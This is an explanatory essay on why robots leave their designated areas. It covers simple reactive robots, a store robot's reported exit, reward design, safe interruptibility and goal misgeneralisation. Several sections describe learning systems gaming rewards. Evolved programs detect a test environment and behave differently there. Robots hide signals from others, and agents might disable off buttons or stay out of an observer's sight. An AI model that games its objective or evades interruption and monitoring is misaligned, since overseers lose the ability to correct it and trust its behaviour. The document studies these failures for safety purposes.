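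In the 3-metre pen, a wall follower driving at 0.3 metres per second would reach the gap within about a minute of reaching the fence. It would do so every time its keeper put it back, even if the keeper had moved the gap. Regular exits, even through a moved gap, therefore do not prove that a controller steers towards the outside. A leftover rule of this kind could also explain IR77's alleged persistence.

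In the early 1960s, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built two robots that roamed its hallways and charged their own batteries. They had no computer. Engineers set their behaviour by plugging cables into a board that connected transistor circuits. The older robot, Mod I, felt its way along the wall with an arm. Switches on the end of the arm formed the outline of an electrical outlet, and when they met a cover plate of the right size, the robot tried to plug itself in. If it detected no current, it unplugged and moved on.

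The hallways turned out to be more dangerous than the engineers had expected. The robots carried switches that detected a drop, to protect them from stairwells, but they could also wander through open doors into cluttered offices while looking for an outlet and have trouble getting out. The engineers therefore added manoeuvres, with names such as "Pirouette", "Rattle-out" and "Panic", that helped the robots get out of offices and free themselves from hanging cables. The panic manoeuvre was a sequence of movements that an engineer had set up with cables, though a visitor who saw it might have thought that the robot was desperate to leave the room.

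The second robot, Mod II, later got a sonar system that guided it down the middle of the hallway and around people. It then had much less need to touch the walls, which had been one way a robot could end up in an office.

### Steering towards light

An open door often lets in light, and a robot that steers towards light may follow it outside. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed how little wiring such steering needs in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple machines. One of these machines has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster the motor connected to it turns.

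Braitenberg described two vehicles, each with a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on either side. In one, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, so a light on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns right, away from the light. In the other, the wires cross, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns left and drives towards the light, going faster as it gets nearer. In a dim room with one door open to the daylight, the vehicle with crossed wires will tend to drive out of the door, while the other will tend to turn away from it. Braitenberg called the chapter on these vehicles "Fear and Aggression", but they differ only in their wiring.

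William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had already built physical robots that steered towards light. He demonstrated the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949 and called them tortoises. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reprints notes from around 1960 that explain how the tortoises worked. Each had one light sensor, one touch switch under its shell and two vacuum tubes that amplified the signals. A single front wheel drove and steered the tortoise, and the light sensor turned with the wheel so that both always pointed the same way.

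In the dark, the steering motor turned the wheel continuously while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise moved across the floor in loops. When the sensor detected a moderate light, a relay stopped the steering motor and put the driving motor on full speed. The tortoise usually drifted off course, lost the light and started turning again, but each correction left it pointing more directly at the lamp. Very bright light switched the steering motor back on at half speed, which made the tortoise veer away.

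When the tortoise touched something, its shell moved and connected the output of the tubes to their input. The tubes then stopped amplifying light signals and switched the motors back and forth about once a second, so the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear of the obstacle. According to the notes, it might edge along an obstacle and round the end, or push a light one aside. These are the two ways in which Gaak supposedly left its paddock, and in the tortoise the same touch reflex produces both. The notes describe the tortoise as "very pertinacious", and IR77 became famous for the same persistence.

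Unlike a robot that roams at random, a tortoise heading for a lamp has a goal in the behavioural sense, which is to reach moderate light. If the light comes from a doorway, the tortoise goes out, but only because the light is there, as moving the light would show. The same mechanism could make a tortoise leave a place that was good for it. Walter put a lamp and a charger in a hutch. When the battery was weak, the tortoise's amplifiers were less sensitive, so it would drive in and recharge. A full battery made the amplifiers sensitive enough for the lamp to repel the tortoise, and it would drive out again. From outside, this would look like an animal that gets hungry, eats and goes off to explore.

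Holland found no record that this cycle ever worked completely. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside" with empty batteries. The lamp also set the original hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charging system to the replacement.

Holland's study also shows that a robot's path may not reveal the mechanism behind it. Walter recorded the tortoises' movements by putting candles on their backs and taking long-exposure photographs. In one of these, a tortoise approaches a bright lamp and circles it at a distance. A commentary from Walter's institute describes this as a search for the best level of light, but Holland points out that the tortoise could have made the same track without ever being repelled by the lamp, just by losing sight of it and turning to find it again. He could not tell which mechanism had produced the track, even though he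 had the circuit diagram, a description of every behaviour and a photograph of the path, which is far more evidence than there is for Gaak and IR77.

### A detour around an obstacle

Many modern robots plan their routes. A typical planner divides a map into small squares, marks each as free or blocked, and computes the shortest path to the next destination. When the robot's sensors detect an obstacle, the planner marks those squares as blocked and recomputes the path.

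Suppose a robot in a shop has to get to a shelf 4 metres away, but a box blocks the aisle. The other indoor route is 14 metres long, while a route out of the front door, along the pavement and in by a side door is 9 metres. A planner that counts only distance sends the robot outside. The designers can prevent this by marking the pavement as forbidden, but if they forget, or if the map shifts by half a metre, the robot leaves the shop to reach a shelf inside it.

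In November 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot put six of its G2 humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and broadcast the trial live. According to ITHome's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”* (2026), the cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin during the night shift, left its set route and ran out of the shop. It was one of two robots that failed their "probation", and the company was going to adjust its rules. ITHome attributes its account of the trial to an official introduction, but the company's press release does not describe the exit. NDTV's English report (2026) names ITHome as its source for the incident, so it is not independent confirmation.

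A robot could plausibly get out while taking a detour around an obstacle. The G2 has all-round cameras and front and rear laser scanners, and it avoids obstacles, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元發布新一代工業級交互式具身作業機器人精靈G2* (2025). World Journal's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」* (2026) reports that when testers stood in the aisle or put boxes there during the trial, the robots stopped and then found a way round. A robot that can do this could also take a detour that leads through the front door.

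But the detour explanation requires the bin to have blocked the robot's route, and ITHome reports only that the bin was full. The blocked route appears in Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026), a Romanian retelling of ITHome's report by way of TechSpot. NDTV adds that the robot failed to return to its position, which ITHome doesn't mention either. If true, this is evidence against a simple detour, which should bring the robot back to its route.

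Even if the full bin blocked nothing, the robot may have had rubbish that it couldn't put down and gone to look for another bin, in which case leaving was a means to its task. Or its software may have coped badly with a situation that was rare in training, which would be an example of capability misgeneralisation. The robot also may not have made the decision alone. World Journal describes a shared system that gave the six robots their jobs and decided, after each result, whether a robot should continue, correct itself or hand over to another. The same system reviewed each operation and stored useful experience, so AgiBot may well have records that would show which explanation is right.

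### Why news reports exaggerate the pattern

A newspaper might report on a robot that leaves the building, but not on one that spends the night bumping into chair legs. Almost all news stories about robots and open doors will therefore be about exits, so we can't use them to estimate how often robots leave.

The size of the hotel chain's fleet gives an idea of how much this matters. In February 2022, Travelodge announced that it had 7,500 robot vacuums for its 579 hotels. Suppose that each of them has a chance $p$ of leaving its hotel at some point in a year because of a missed reading or a badly placed door, and that the $N$ robots are independent of one another. The probability of at least one exit is:

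$$P(\text{at least one exit}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is only 1 in 1,000, the probability for 7,500 robots is over 99.9 per cent, and the chain should expect seven or eight exits a year. A story about one exit is thus almost certain to turn up even if no robot in the fleet ever steers towards a door. It would be equally certain if some of them did, so the story gives hardly any reason to prefer one explanation to the other. (The Cambridge machine left before the announcement, and Travelodge did not say how many robots were running by then.)

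A high rate of exits would be more informative than a single story, but calculating one requires knowing how often robots met an open door and stayed inside. Travelodge gave no such figure. The AgiBot trial comes closer, because the company published a count of 1,730 ordinary tasks in 24 hours, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. The exit still made some of the headlines. Zakon.kz said in the title of *Робот-уборщик сбежал из магазина в Китае во время первой смены* (2026) that the cleaning robot had run away from the shop, and Cotidianul said in *VIDEO Doi roboți au picat testul angajării în China* that it had fled from work.

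The selection often starts before any journalist arrives. Mod II at Johns Hopkins ran for 1,929 hours and spent 1,669 of them charging. When reporters and other guests visited, its operators could use a radio signal to make it search for an outlet even though its battery was not low. The BBC's 1950 film of Elmer and Elsie made the tortoises look livelier and more purposeful than they were. Holland found that part of the film runs at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the final scene, in which she heads straight for her hutch.

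Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* describes AgiBot's livestream as mainly good advertising and not a serious experiment. The company presented the robots as trainees on probation, and the results in ITHome described the robot that restocked the shelves too slowly as slacking and the cleaner as having deserted its post. An audience that has followed the robots as employees for 24 hours is likely to interpret it as a walkout when one of them goes through the door.

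## How can a reward make leaving pay?

Training pushes a controller towards whatever scores points. A robot can therefore learn to leave its area if the reward formula gives more points for leaving than for staying, even if nobody wrote "go outside" into the formula. This explanation fits Gaak poorly, because the team at Magna selected its robots for energy and there was none in the car park. For other robots, some sensible design choices can make leaving score higher than staying.

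### Leaving to stop losing points

Designers often subtract one point from a robot's score at each step to encourage it to finish quickly. They also divide training into *episodes*, separate attempts that end when the robot finishes the task, runs out of time or crosses a boundary. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they let a robot stop losing points by crossing the boundary.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and pays 100 points if the robot succeeds. Each step costs a point, and the nearest boundary is 5 steps away. If $p$ is the robot's chance of success, the average scores are:

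$$V_{\text{stay}} = 100p - 50 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{leave}} = -5$$

A beginner robot that succeeds 30 per cent of the time scores −20 on average if it stays, so it does better by leaving. At a success rate of 60 per cent, it averages +10 by staying, and leaving would lower its score. The two options are equal at 45 per cent, so the robot should stop leaving once its success rate rises above that.

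A robot that drives straight to the boundary gets no practice at its task, so it may never become good enough to do better by staying. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes this kind of problem in a simulated balancing task. When the agent was receiving penalties and could end an episode early, "false optima" appeared, which are solutions better than all slightly different ones but much worse than some solution further away. A learning algorithm that improves the controller in small steps can get stuck at one.

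The sign of the rewards matters because episodes differ in length. If every episode lasted 50 steps, subtracting a point from each step would lower all the scores equally and leave the best behaviour unchanged. Once the robot can end an episode early, the same subtraction favours short episodes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent receives 0 once its existence ends, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best if they range from −1 to 0.

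Simulated learners show both tendencies. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to imitate experts in several small computer worlds. When all rewards were positive, the agents learned none of the tasks and prolonged every episode to the time limit. When all rewards were negative, the agents did well in worlds where an episode could end only with success. In a world with other ways to end an episode, they finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. *DERAIL* (2020) tests algorithms for such a bias in a world with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. One version of the test gives a reward of +1 per step and the other gives −1, so an algorithm that always favors long episodes, or always favors short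 ones, will fail one version.

Researchers also end episodes at a boundary when they train physical robots. In the experiments in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends if the robot's hand stays outside the permitted workspace for several steps in a row, and the robot receives no further penalty. This rule discourages leaving if the robot would otherwise have kept earning points. *DeepMimic* (2018) used early endings in this way to discourage simulated characters from falling over. But the same rule rewards leaving if the robot would otherwise have kept losing points.

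A controller trained with this kind of reward may learn to steer towards the boundary. Its exits would then be escapes, even though nothing outside attracts it. When an episode ends for a wheeled robot on a real floor, a person often picks it up and carries it back, and they would see it head for the edge every time they put it down.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* suggests either a penalty for ending the episode early or a bonus for every step that doesn't end it. In the example above, a robot that always fails its task loses 50 points by staying, so the penalty for leaving would have to be more than 45 points to keep it in. A bonus of one point per step would cancel the point it loses each step, removing its reason to leave but also its reason to finish quickly. With a larger bonus, the robot might put off finishing the task, like the agents that dragged out every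 episode.

### Leaving to see something new

In some tasks, a robot could practise for hours without earning any reward. Designers may therefore add a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places. One common version divides the floor into cells and adds a reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ for each visit, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $N$ is the number of visits to that cell so far, including the current one.

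The robot receives a reward of $\beta$ for visiting a new cell, but only $\beta/20$ for a cell it has visited 400 times. If somebody opens the door once the robot has visited every cell in the room that often, the first cell outside gives twenty times the reward of any cell inside. The designers wanted the robot to explore the room, but their formula rewards exploration anywhere.

This explains a first exit better than persistent attempts to leave, because the bonus wears off, though slowly. If the keepers carry the robot back each time, its 25th visit to the first cell outside still earns a bonus of $\beta/5$, four times the bonus for a familiar cell in the room. They might see it leave dozens of times before the attraction faded, but they could tell from a log whether the exits were becoming rarer.

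There is no evidence that Promobot IR77 had a novelty bonus. If it had one, the alleged rewriting of its memory would probably have deleted the visit counts and made every cell in the laboratory new again. The robot should then have had less reason to leave just after a rewrite, but the company's co-founder said it kept heading for the exit. The bonus would also have affected its behavior only if the robot was still learning or its controller used the counts directly.

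### A boundary that the reward leaves out

Sometimes the reward pays for exactly the skill that the designers want and simply doesn't mention where the robot should use it. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, taught a four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk by trial and error on a real floor. For walking forwards, their reward at each step was:

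$$r_t = \Delta x_t - 0.001\,|\ddot{a}_t|^2$$

Here $\Delta x_t$ is the distance that the robot moved in the direction it faced at the start of the episode, and $\ddot{a}_t$ is the acceleration requested of its motors, which the formula penalises to discourage jerky movements. The training area measured 5 by 2 metres, but the formula doesn't account for its boundary, so a robot that walks straight out scores better than one that stops at the edge. This is a very common kind of reward misspecification, and it gets worse as the robot gets better at walking. Without someone to carry it back, the robot would leave the area within a few attempts.

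The robot could not have been trying to leave, though. Its controller received the motor angles, the body's tilt and rotation, and its own recent actions. It had no information about the robot's position in the room, so it could not steer toward the edge or away from it.

Ha and colleagues kept the reward and added a simple program that chose what the robot should practise next. They trained separate controllers for walking forwards and backwards and, in one experiment, for turning left and right. Before each episode, the program checked where the centre of the area lay relative to the robot. If the centre was behind it, the robot practised walking backwards. This required each controller to move the robot at least slightly in the right direction before it had learned to walk properly. In their tests, a controller usually moved the robot a centimetre after 10 to 20 attempts.

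A robot that covered a lot of ground in one episode could still get out, so the system also ended an episode when the robot was close to the boundary and moving towards it. After such a stop, the learning algorithm still counted the rewards it estimated the robot would have earned by walking on, so the robot had no incentive to seek or avoid these stops.

On flat ground, two of the three training runs needed no human intervention. In the third, someone had to move the robot twice after it got stuck in a corner. An earlier system without the scheduling program had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. Training on a soft mattress and on a surface of rubber doormats required 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attribute largely to the smaller areas. In their simulations, which counted only exits, the robot with the scheduling program left the area only 5 to 10 per cent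 as often as a robot that learned a single task.

*SHOES* (2026), a method for adapting a legged robot's walking skills to new hardware, warns of the same problem, since random practice commands can drive the robot out of its workspace. Its remedy, SafeBox, picks a random point inside a user-drawn rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards it. When the robot gets close or a timer runs out, SafeBox picks another point. As in the Minitaur experiments, the learned controller never receives the robot's position or the limits of the workspace. It still only follows speed and direction commands.

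If someone switched off SafeBox or the Minitaur scheduler, the robot could walk out of the area with its controller unchanged. An investigator who finds such a robot in the corridor should therefore check the program that gave the commands before asking what the neural network had learned.

Another line of research avoids resets. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes "single-shot learning", in which a robot learns a skill in one continuous run, without separate episodes. This is useful where nobody can return the robot to its starting position. It also removes any incentive to end an episode early. But each exit is more serious for a mobile robot trained this way, because nobody is there to carry it back.

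### What a robot learns from being stopped

Carrying a robot back into confinement can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes an imaginary warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for 0.6 points or fetch boxes from outside for 1 point. Its owners give more points for fetching because they consider it more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing.

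If we ignore the step the robot spends going out, the outdoor job now earns it 0.5 points on average, which is less than it earns by sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its owners gave it the right reward. The learning algorithm treats the person with the off switch as part of the outdoor environment, like the rain.

Here the interruptions happen to keep the robot in, which many keepers would welcome. But a robot that loses points when people stop it could also learn to prevent this, for example by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong also want to rule out the opposite, a robot that learns to seek interruptions. The robot that crossed a boundary to escape its penalty for each step would fit that description, since being picked up ends the penalty.

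Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the controller. In the simplest case, the robot then follows this mixture:

$$\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

$\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the robot's own policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "stop" or "go back inside". $I(s)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the takeover then happens. $\theta$ has to start below 1 so that the robot sometimes gets to try the actions that people usually interrupt, but it can approach 1 over time.

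A learning algorithm is *safely interruptible* if these takeovers do not distort what it learns in the long run. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does depends on a detail of how it learns. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

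$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

The reward just received is $r$, and $s'$ is the new state. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced one. The interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's.

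In an example by Orseau and Armstrong, a robot with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 points per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, for a total value of $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. Elsewhere it can earn 1 point per step, for a value of 2 without interruptions, but someone may force it into an action that earns no reward. If this happens at least half the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay where nobody interrupts, while Q-learning still learns to prefer the second option. A small change fixes Sarsa. When a person forces an action, the learning update uses one drawn from the robot's own policy instead.

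The proofs for these two algorithms assume that there are finitely many states, that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that it has endless chances to try every action. A neural network that controls a walking robot doesn't meet these conditions. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an ideal agent that no computer could run, but they leave open whether *policy search*, which adjusts the controller directly instead of using a table of values, can easily be made safe. Many robot controllers are produced this way. Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop at two every night, may need a different solution, because the robot should prepare for them.

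Safe interruptibility does not keep a robot inside. If the warehouse robot had it, the robot would go out again the next day, however often someone had carried it in from the rain, because those rescues would not have affected what it learned. It would be working as designed, though its keepers might call it stubborn. People attributed the same persistence to IR77, although there is no report that IR77 learned this way.

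*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) takes the opposite approach and lets the agent learn from being stopped. In its model, an observer tolerates some bad behaviour but becomes more likely to end the episode as it accumulates. The agent earns no reward after that, so it has to work out from the stops what the observer dislikes. This suits owners who cannot write their preferences into the reward. But a robot trained this way loses reward when it is stopped, and it could reduce that loss either by behaving well or by staying out of the observer's sight.

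A robot's score may not show which of these it has learned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives its simulated tests, including one for safe interruptibility, a second measure of performance that the agents never receive. An agent that dodges interruptions can earn a high reward and still do badly on the hidden measure.

### Loopholes that evolution found

Training by evolution can go wrong in the same ways, since it copies whatever scores well. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose these from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits", so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. Most of the cases happened entirely inside computers.

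In one simulation, Karl Sims scored virtual creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movements to cross the ground. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, because falling was a quick way to gain speed. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring it.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with physical robots built like Braitenberg's vehicles, except that the connection strengths evolved. The robots learned to reach the light, as intended, but some backed into it while facing the dark, and others spun as they approached it. Spinning was more robust because it coped better with differences between the robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in a corner. The score was not at fault, but if one of these robots had backed out through a bright doorway, few people watching would have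 guessed that it was heading for the light.

In Sara Mitri's experiments, real and simulated robots earned points for finding food, represented by a red light, and could signal with their own blue lights. When conditions favoured competition, the researchers expected the robots to keep their blue lights off. Some still lit up after finding food, but drove behind the food source, where the others could not see them. Selection could produce this behaviour without the robots intending secrecy, as long as those that happened to hide their lights left more copies than those that didn't.

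### Where penalties fail

The obvious fix is to deduct points for leaving, but the size of the penalty needed depends on what the robot can earn outside. For the office robot from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9, staying was worth 10 points and leaving about 17.7. A penalty of 10 points on arrival in the corridor reduces the value of leaving to about 11.8, so the robot still leaves. Staying becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 13 points. If the corridor yielded five points a minute instead of three, the penalty would have to exceed about 33.

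A very large penalty can also cause problems. Ha and colleagues simulated a robot learning to walk and tested fixed penalties for tilting too far, which is how it fell. Without a penalty, the robot fell more than 100 times during training. A well-chosen penalty produced the fewest falls, but one a hundred times as large interfered with learning to walk. Similarly, a penalty for leaving could interfere with cleaning if it taught a robot to avoid the dirt near the door. Finding the right penalty takes many training runs, which is impractical on a machine that wears out.

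A penalty also depends on a sensor, and the robot may learn to avoid triggering the sensor instead of avoiding the event. In an anecdote from 2018, a Roomba's owner connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. The story rests on the owner's short description, but the logic is sound and also applies to exits. If only the front of a robot can detect the doorway, it can reverse out of the room without triggering a penalty for detected crossings.

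Sometimes the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing useful. In the project log *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist describes a physical robot that moved at a fixed speed, steered using a single camera, and lost points for collisions. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have done forever with enough space. A penalty for leaving might likewise produce a robot that avoids the door but never cleans the floor.

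Penalties that apply only during an inspection can fail to change behaviour at other times. Lehman and colleagues report a simulation in which Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, and the programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He succeeded by tracking the copying rates of whole lineages outside the test. Robot keepers face a similar problem if they check for escapes in only one familiar pen.

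And a penalty teaches nothing if the robot never incurs it, as in the training rooms where the door was always shut.

### Where hard limits fail

A hard limit overrides the controller or blocks its movement instead of changing its score, so it works even when the reward is wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, built limits into the control system of a six-legged robot and tested it on snowy slopes and stairs. Their approach lets engineers add constraints during or after training. The dangers they list are colliding joints, overworked motors and slipping feet. A limit blocks only what somebody thought to forbid, so a robot could obey all of these and still walk out of the gate.

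Engineers may also call a limit a constraint even when the robot can break it. Ha and colleagues limited how far Minitaur's body should tilt, and their algorithm raised the penalty for tilting when the robot broke the limit. In simulation, the robot still fell about 40 times while learning. The algorithm enforced the limit on average, by adjusting the rewards, and did not physically prevent any particular fall.

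A wall confines a robot only if the designer's assumptions about the wall are correct. During the development of the video game NERO, players placed walls around simulated robots to teach them to walk round obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game's software. Real fences can have flaws too, such as loose panels. In another simulation, a robot arm had to reach targets although a programming error had disabled its main motor. It evolved a way to turn the whole arm without that motor, by whipping its elbow back and using the momentum.

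Virtual boundaries also shift whenever the robot misjudges its position. An override can interfere with learning, as in the warehouse example, unless the algorithm ignores the interruptions.

A hard limit doesn't undo what a bad incentive has already taught the controller. Suppose the office robot has learned to collect dust in the corridor, and its owners then install a gate. With further training, the robot may stop driving to the gate, because doing so earns no reward. If training is over, it may keep driving there every evening for years and go through when somebody leaves the gate open.

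## Can training produce a goal of leaving that nobody rewarded?

A robot can learn to head for the door even if its reward is exactly what the designers intended and gives nothing for leaving. Training scores only what the robot does in the training rooms. If two goals lead to the same behaviour there, they earn the same score, and the robot may learn the wrong one.

### The charger by the door

Suppose designers want a robot to drive to its charger when the battery runs low. They train it in 10,000 simulated rooms with different shapes and furniture. The robot gets 1 point for reaching the charger, and the episode ends. In every room, the charger stands beside a closed door. After training, the robot finds the charger from any starting point. Its new owners put the charger against the far wall and leave the door open.

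Compare the designers' reward with one that they never wrote, which gives 1 point for reaching the patch of floor beside the door. In the training rooms the charger stands on that patch, so every policy $\pi$ earns the same score under both:

$$J_{\text{charger}}(\pi) = J_{\text{door}}(\pi)$$

The learning algorithm uses only the sensor readings, the movements and the points. If the designers had rewarded reaching the door instead, all of these would have been the same, and so would the controller, given the same random numbers. Training in ten million more rooms of this kind would not help, because they contain no information about which goal the designers had in mind.

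In the owners' house, the two goals lead to different places. A robot that learned to go to the charger crosses to the far wall, where the charger is. One that learned to go to the door steers neatly round the sofa, passes the charger and reaches the doorway. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the robot may then continue into the street. Every training episode ended at the charger, so the robot never got feedback about what to do beyond it.

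A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the charger stands somewhere else in 1 room out of 100. A robot that always drives to the door fails in those rooms and averages 0.99 points, while a perfect robot averages 1. Training usually stops a little short of a perfect score, and if it accepts any robot within 0.02 points of the best, it can accept the one that drives to the door. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, then some controller that pursues the wrong goal counts as nearly optimal. The proof establishes that training can end this way, but not how often it will.

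Their remedy is to choose the training rooms by *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible score in a given room $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

$V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in that room. The robot that drives to the door has a regret of 0 in the usual rooms and 1 in a room with the charger elsewhere. A second program searches for rooms with high regret and adds them to the training, so the robot keeps meeting misplaced chargers until it learns to drive to them. In experiments with simple grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary random sampling, though they also sometimes failed. The second program can only find these rooms if the designers built a simulator that can put the charger somewhere else.

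### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco and colleagues gave the first clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, all in simulation. The program that ran past the coin was playing a game called CoinRun. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for a memorised sequence of moves to work.

Putting the coin in a random place, instead of at the right-hand end, in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the program much better at going for the coin in new levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. The program then also found coins near the start, where there had been none in training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the program kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. The charger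 robot's owners can't score it at home either, so a similar method might suit them.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the program would do if it could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The program had been rewarded only for coins, yet it left the area where all its training took place. This is probably the closest thing to a learned exit in the literature, although the program was heading right and had no particular tendency to get out, so it would have stayed in if the way out had been on the left.

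In the first maze experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Varying the position during training helped less than it had in CoinRun. When the cheese could lie anywhere in a small region around the corner, the mouse still used the corner as a guide, and this tendency faded only once the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't take the 2 per cent from CoinRun as a general rule for how often to move a robot's charger.

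In another maze, a program was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. This was an error if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, but points out that even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. A roaming robot finds the gap in its pen in much the same way.

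### Which goal training picks

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute may depend on simpler features or give the learner something to aim at more often. They illustrate the second case with a maze in which the program earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

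By this reasoning, the charger robot is more likely to learn to seek the door than the charger. A door is large, looks much the same in every room and is visible from across the room, whereas a charger is a small box near the floor that a chair can hide. But such guesses are unreliable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. Both experiments used neural networks that learned from images of mazes, so the different results must come from details such as the objects or the network design.

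Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects. The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $u$ and modelled the chance that an agent picks object A over object B as:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

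If A scores 2 points more than B, the agent should pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was picked more often in about 90 per cent of the rest. So an agent can have stable preferences among things that nobody rewarded, and in principle an open door could rank high among them.

The order of training also mattered. Most of the agents learned to find one object and then, in a second stage, another. After the second stage, they were still drawn to what they had learned to seek in the first, even when it no longer had anything to do with the reward. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important, and the agents learned less about the new object's other features. Suppose the charger robot had previously carried parcels to the door. If its designers then retrained it with the charger beside the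 same door, its habit of going to the door would already earn the full reward. It might then learn very little about chargers, and an investigator who looked only at the latest reward would not notice the problem.

### Does a trained system aim at reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that ordinary training doesn't produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained on eating pizza, for example, would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever led to it during training, and the finished network need not represent reward at all. So if the charger robot goes to the door, it is usually wrong to say that it was after the points and mistaken about where to get them. Training might give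 the robot a strong tendency to drive to chargers or doors, but it would have no reason to press a button that handed out points unless it had come across the button in training.

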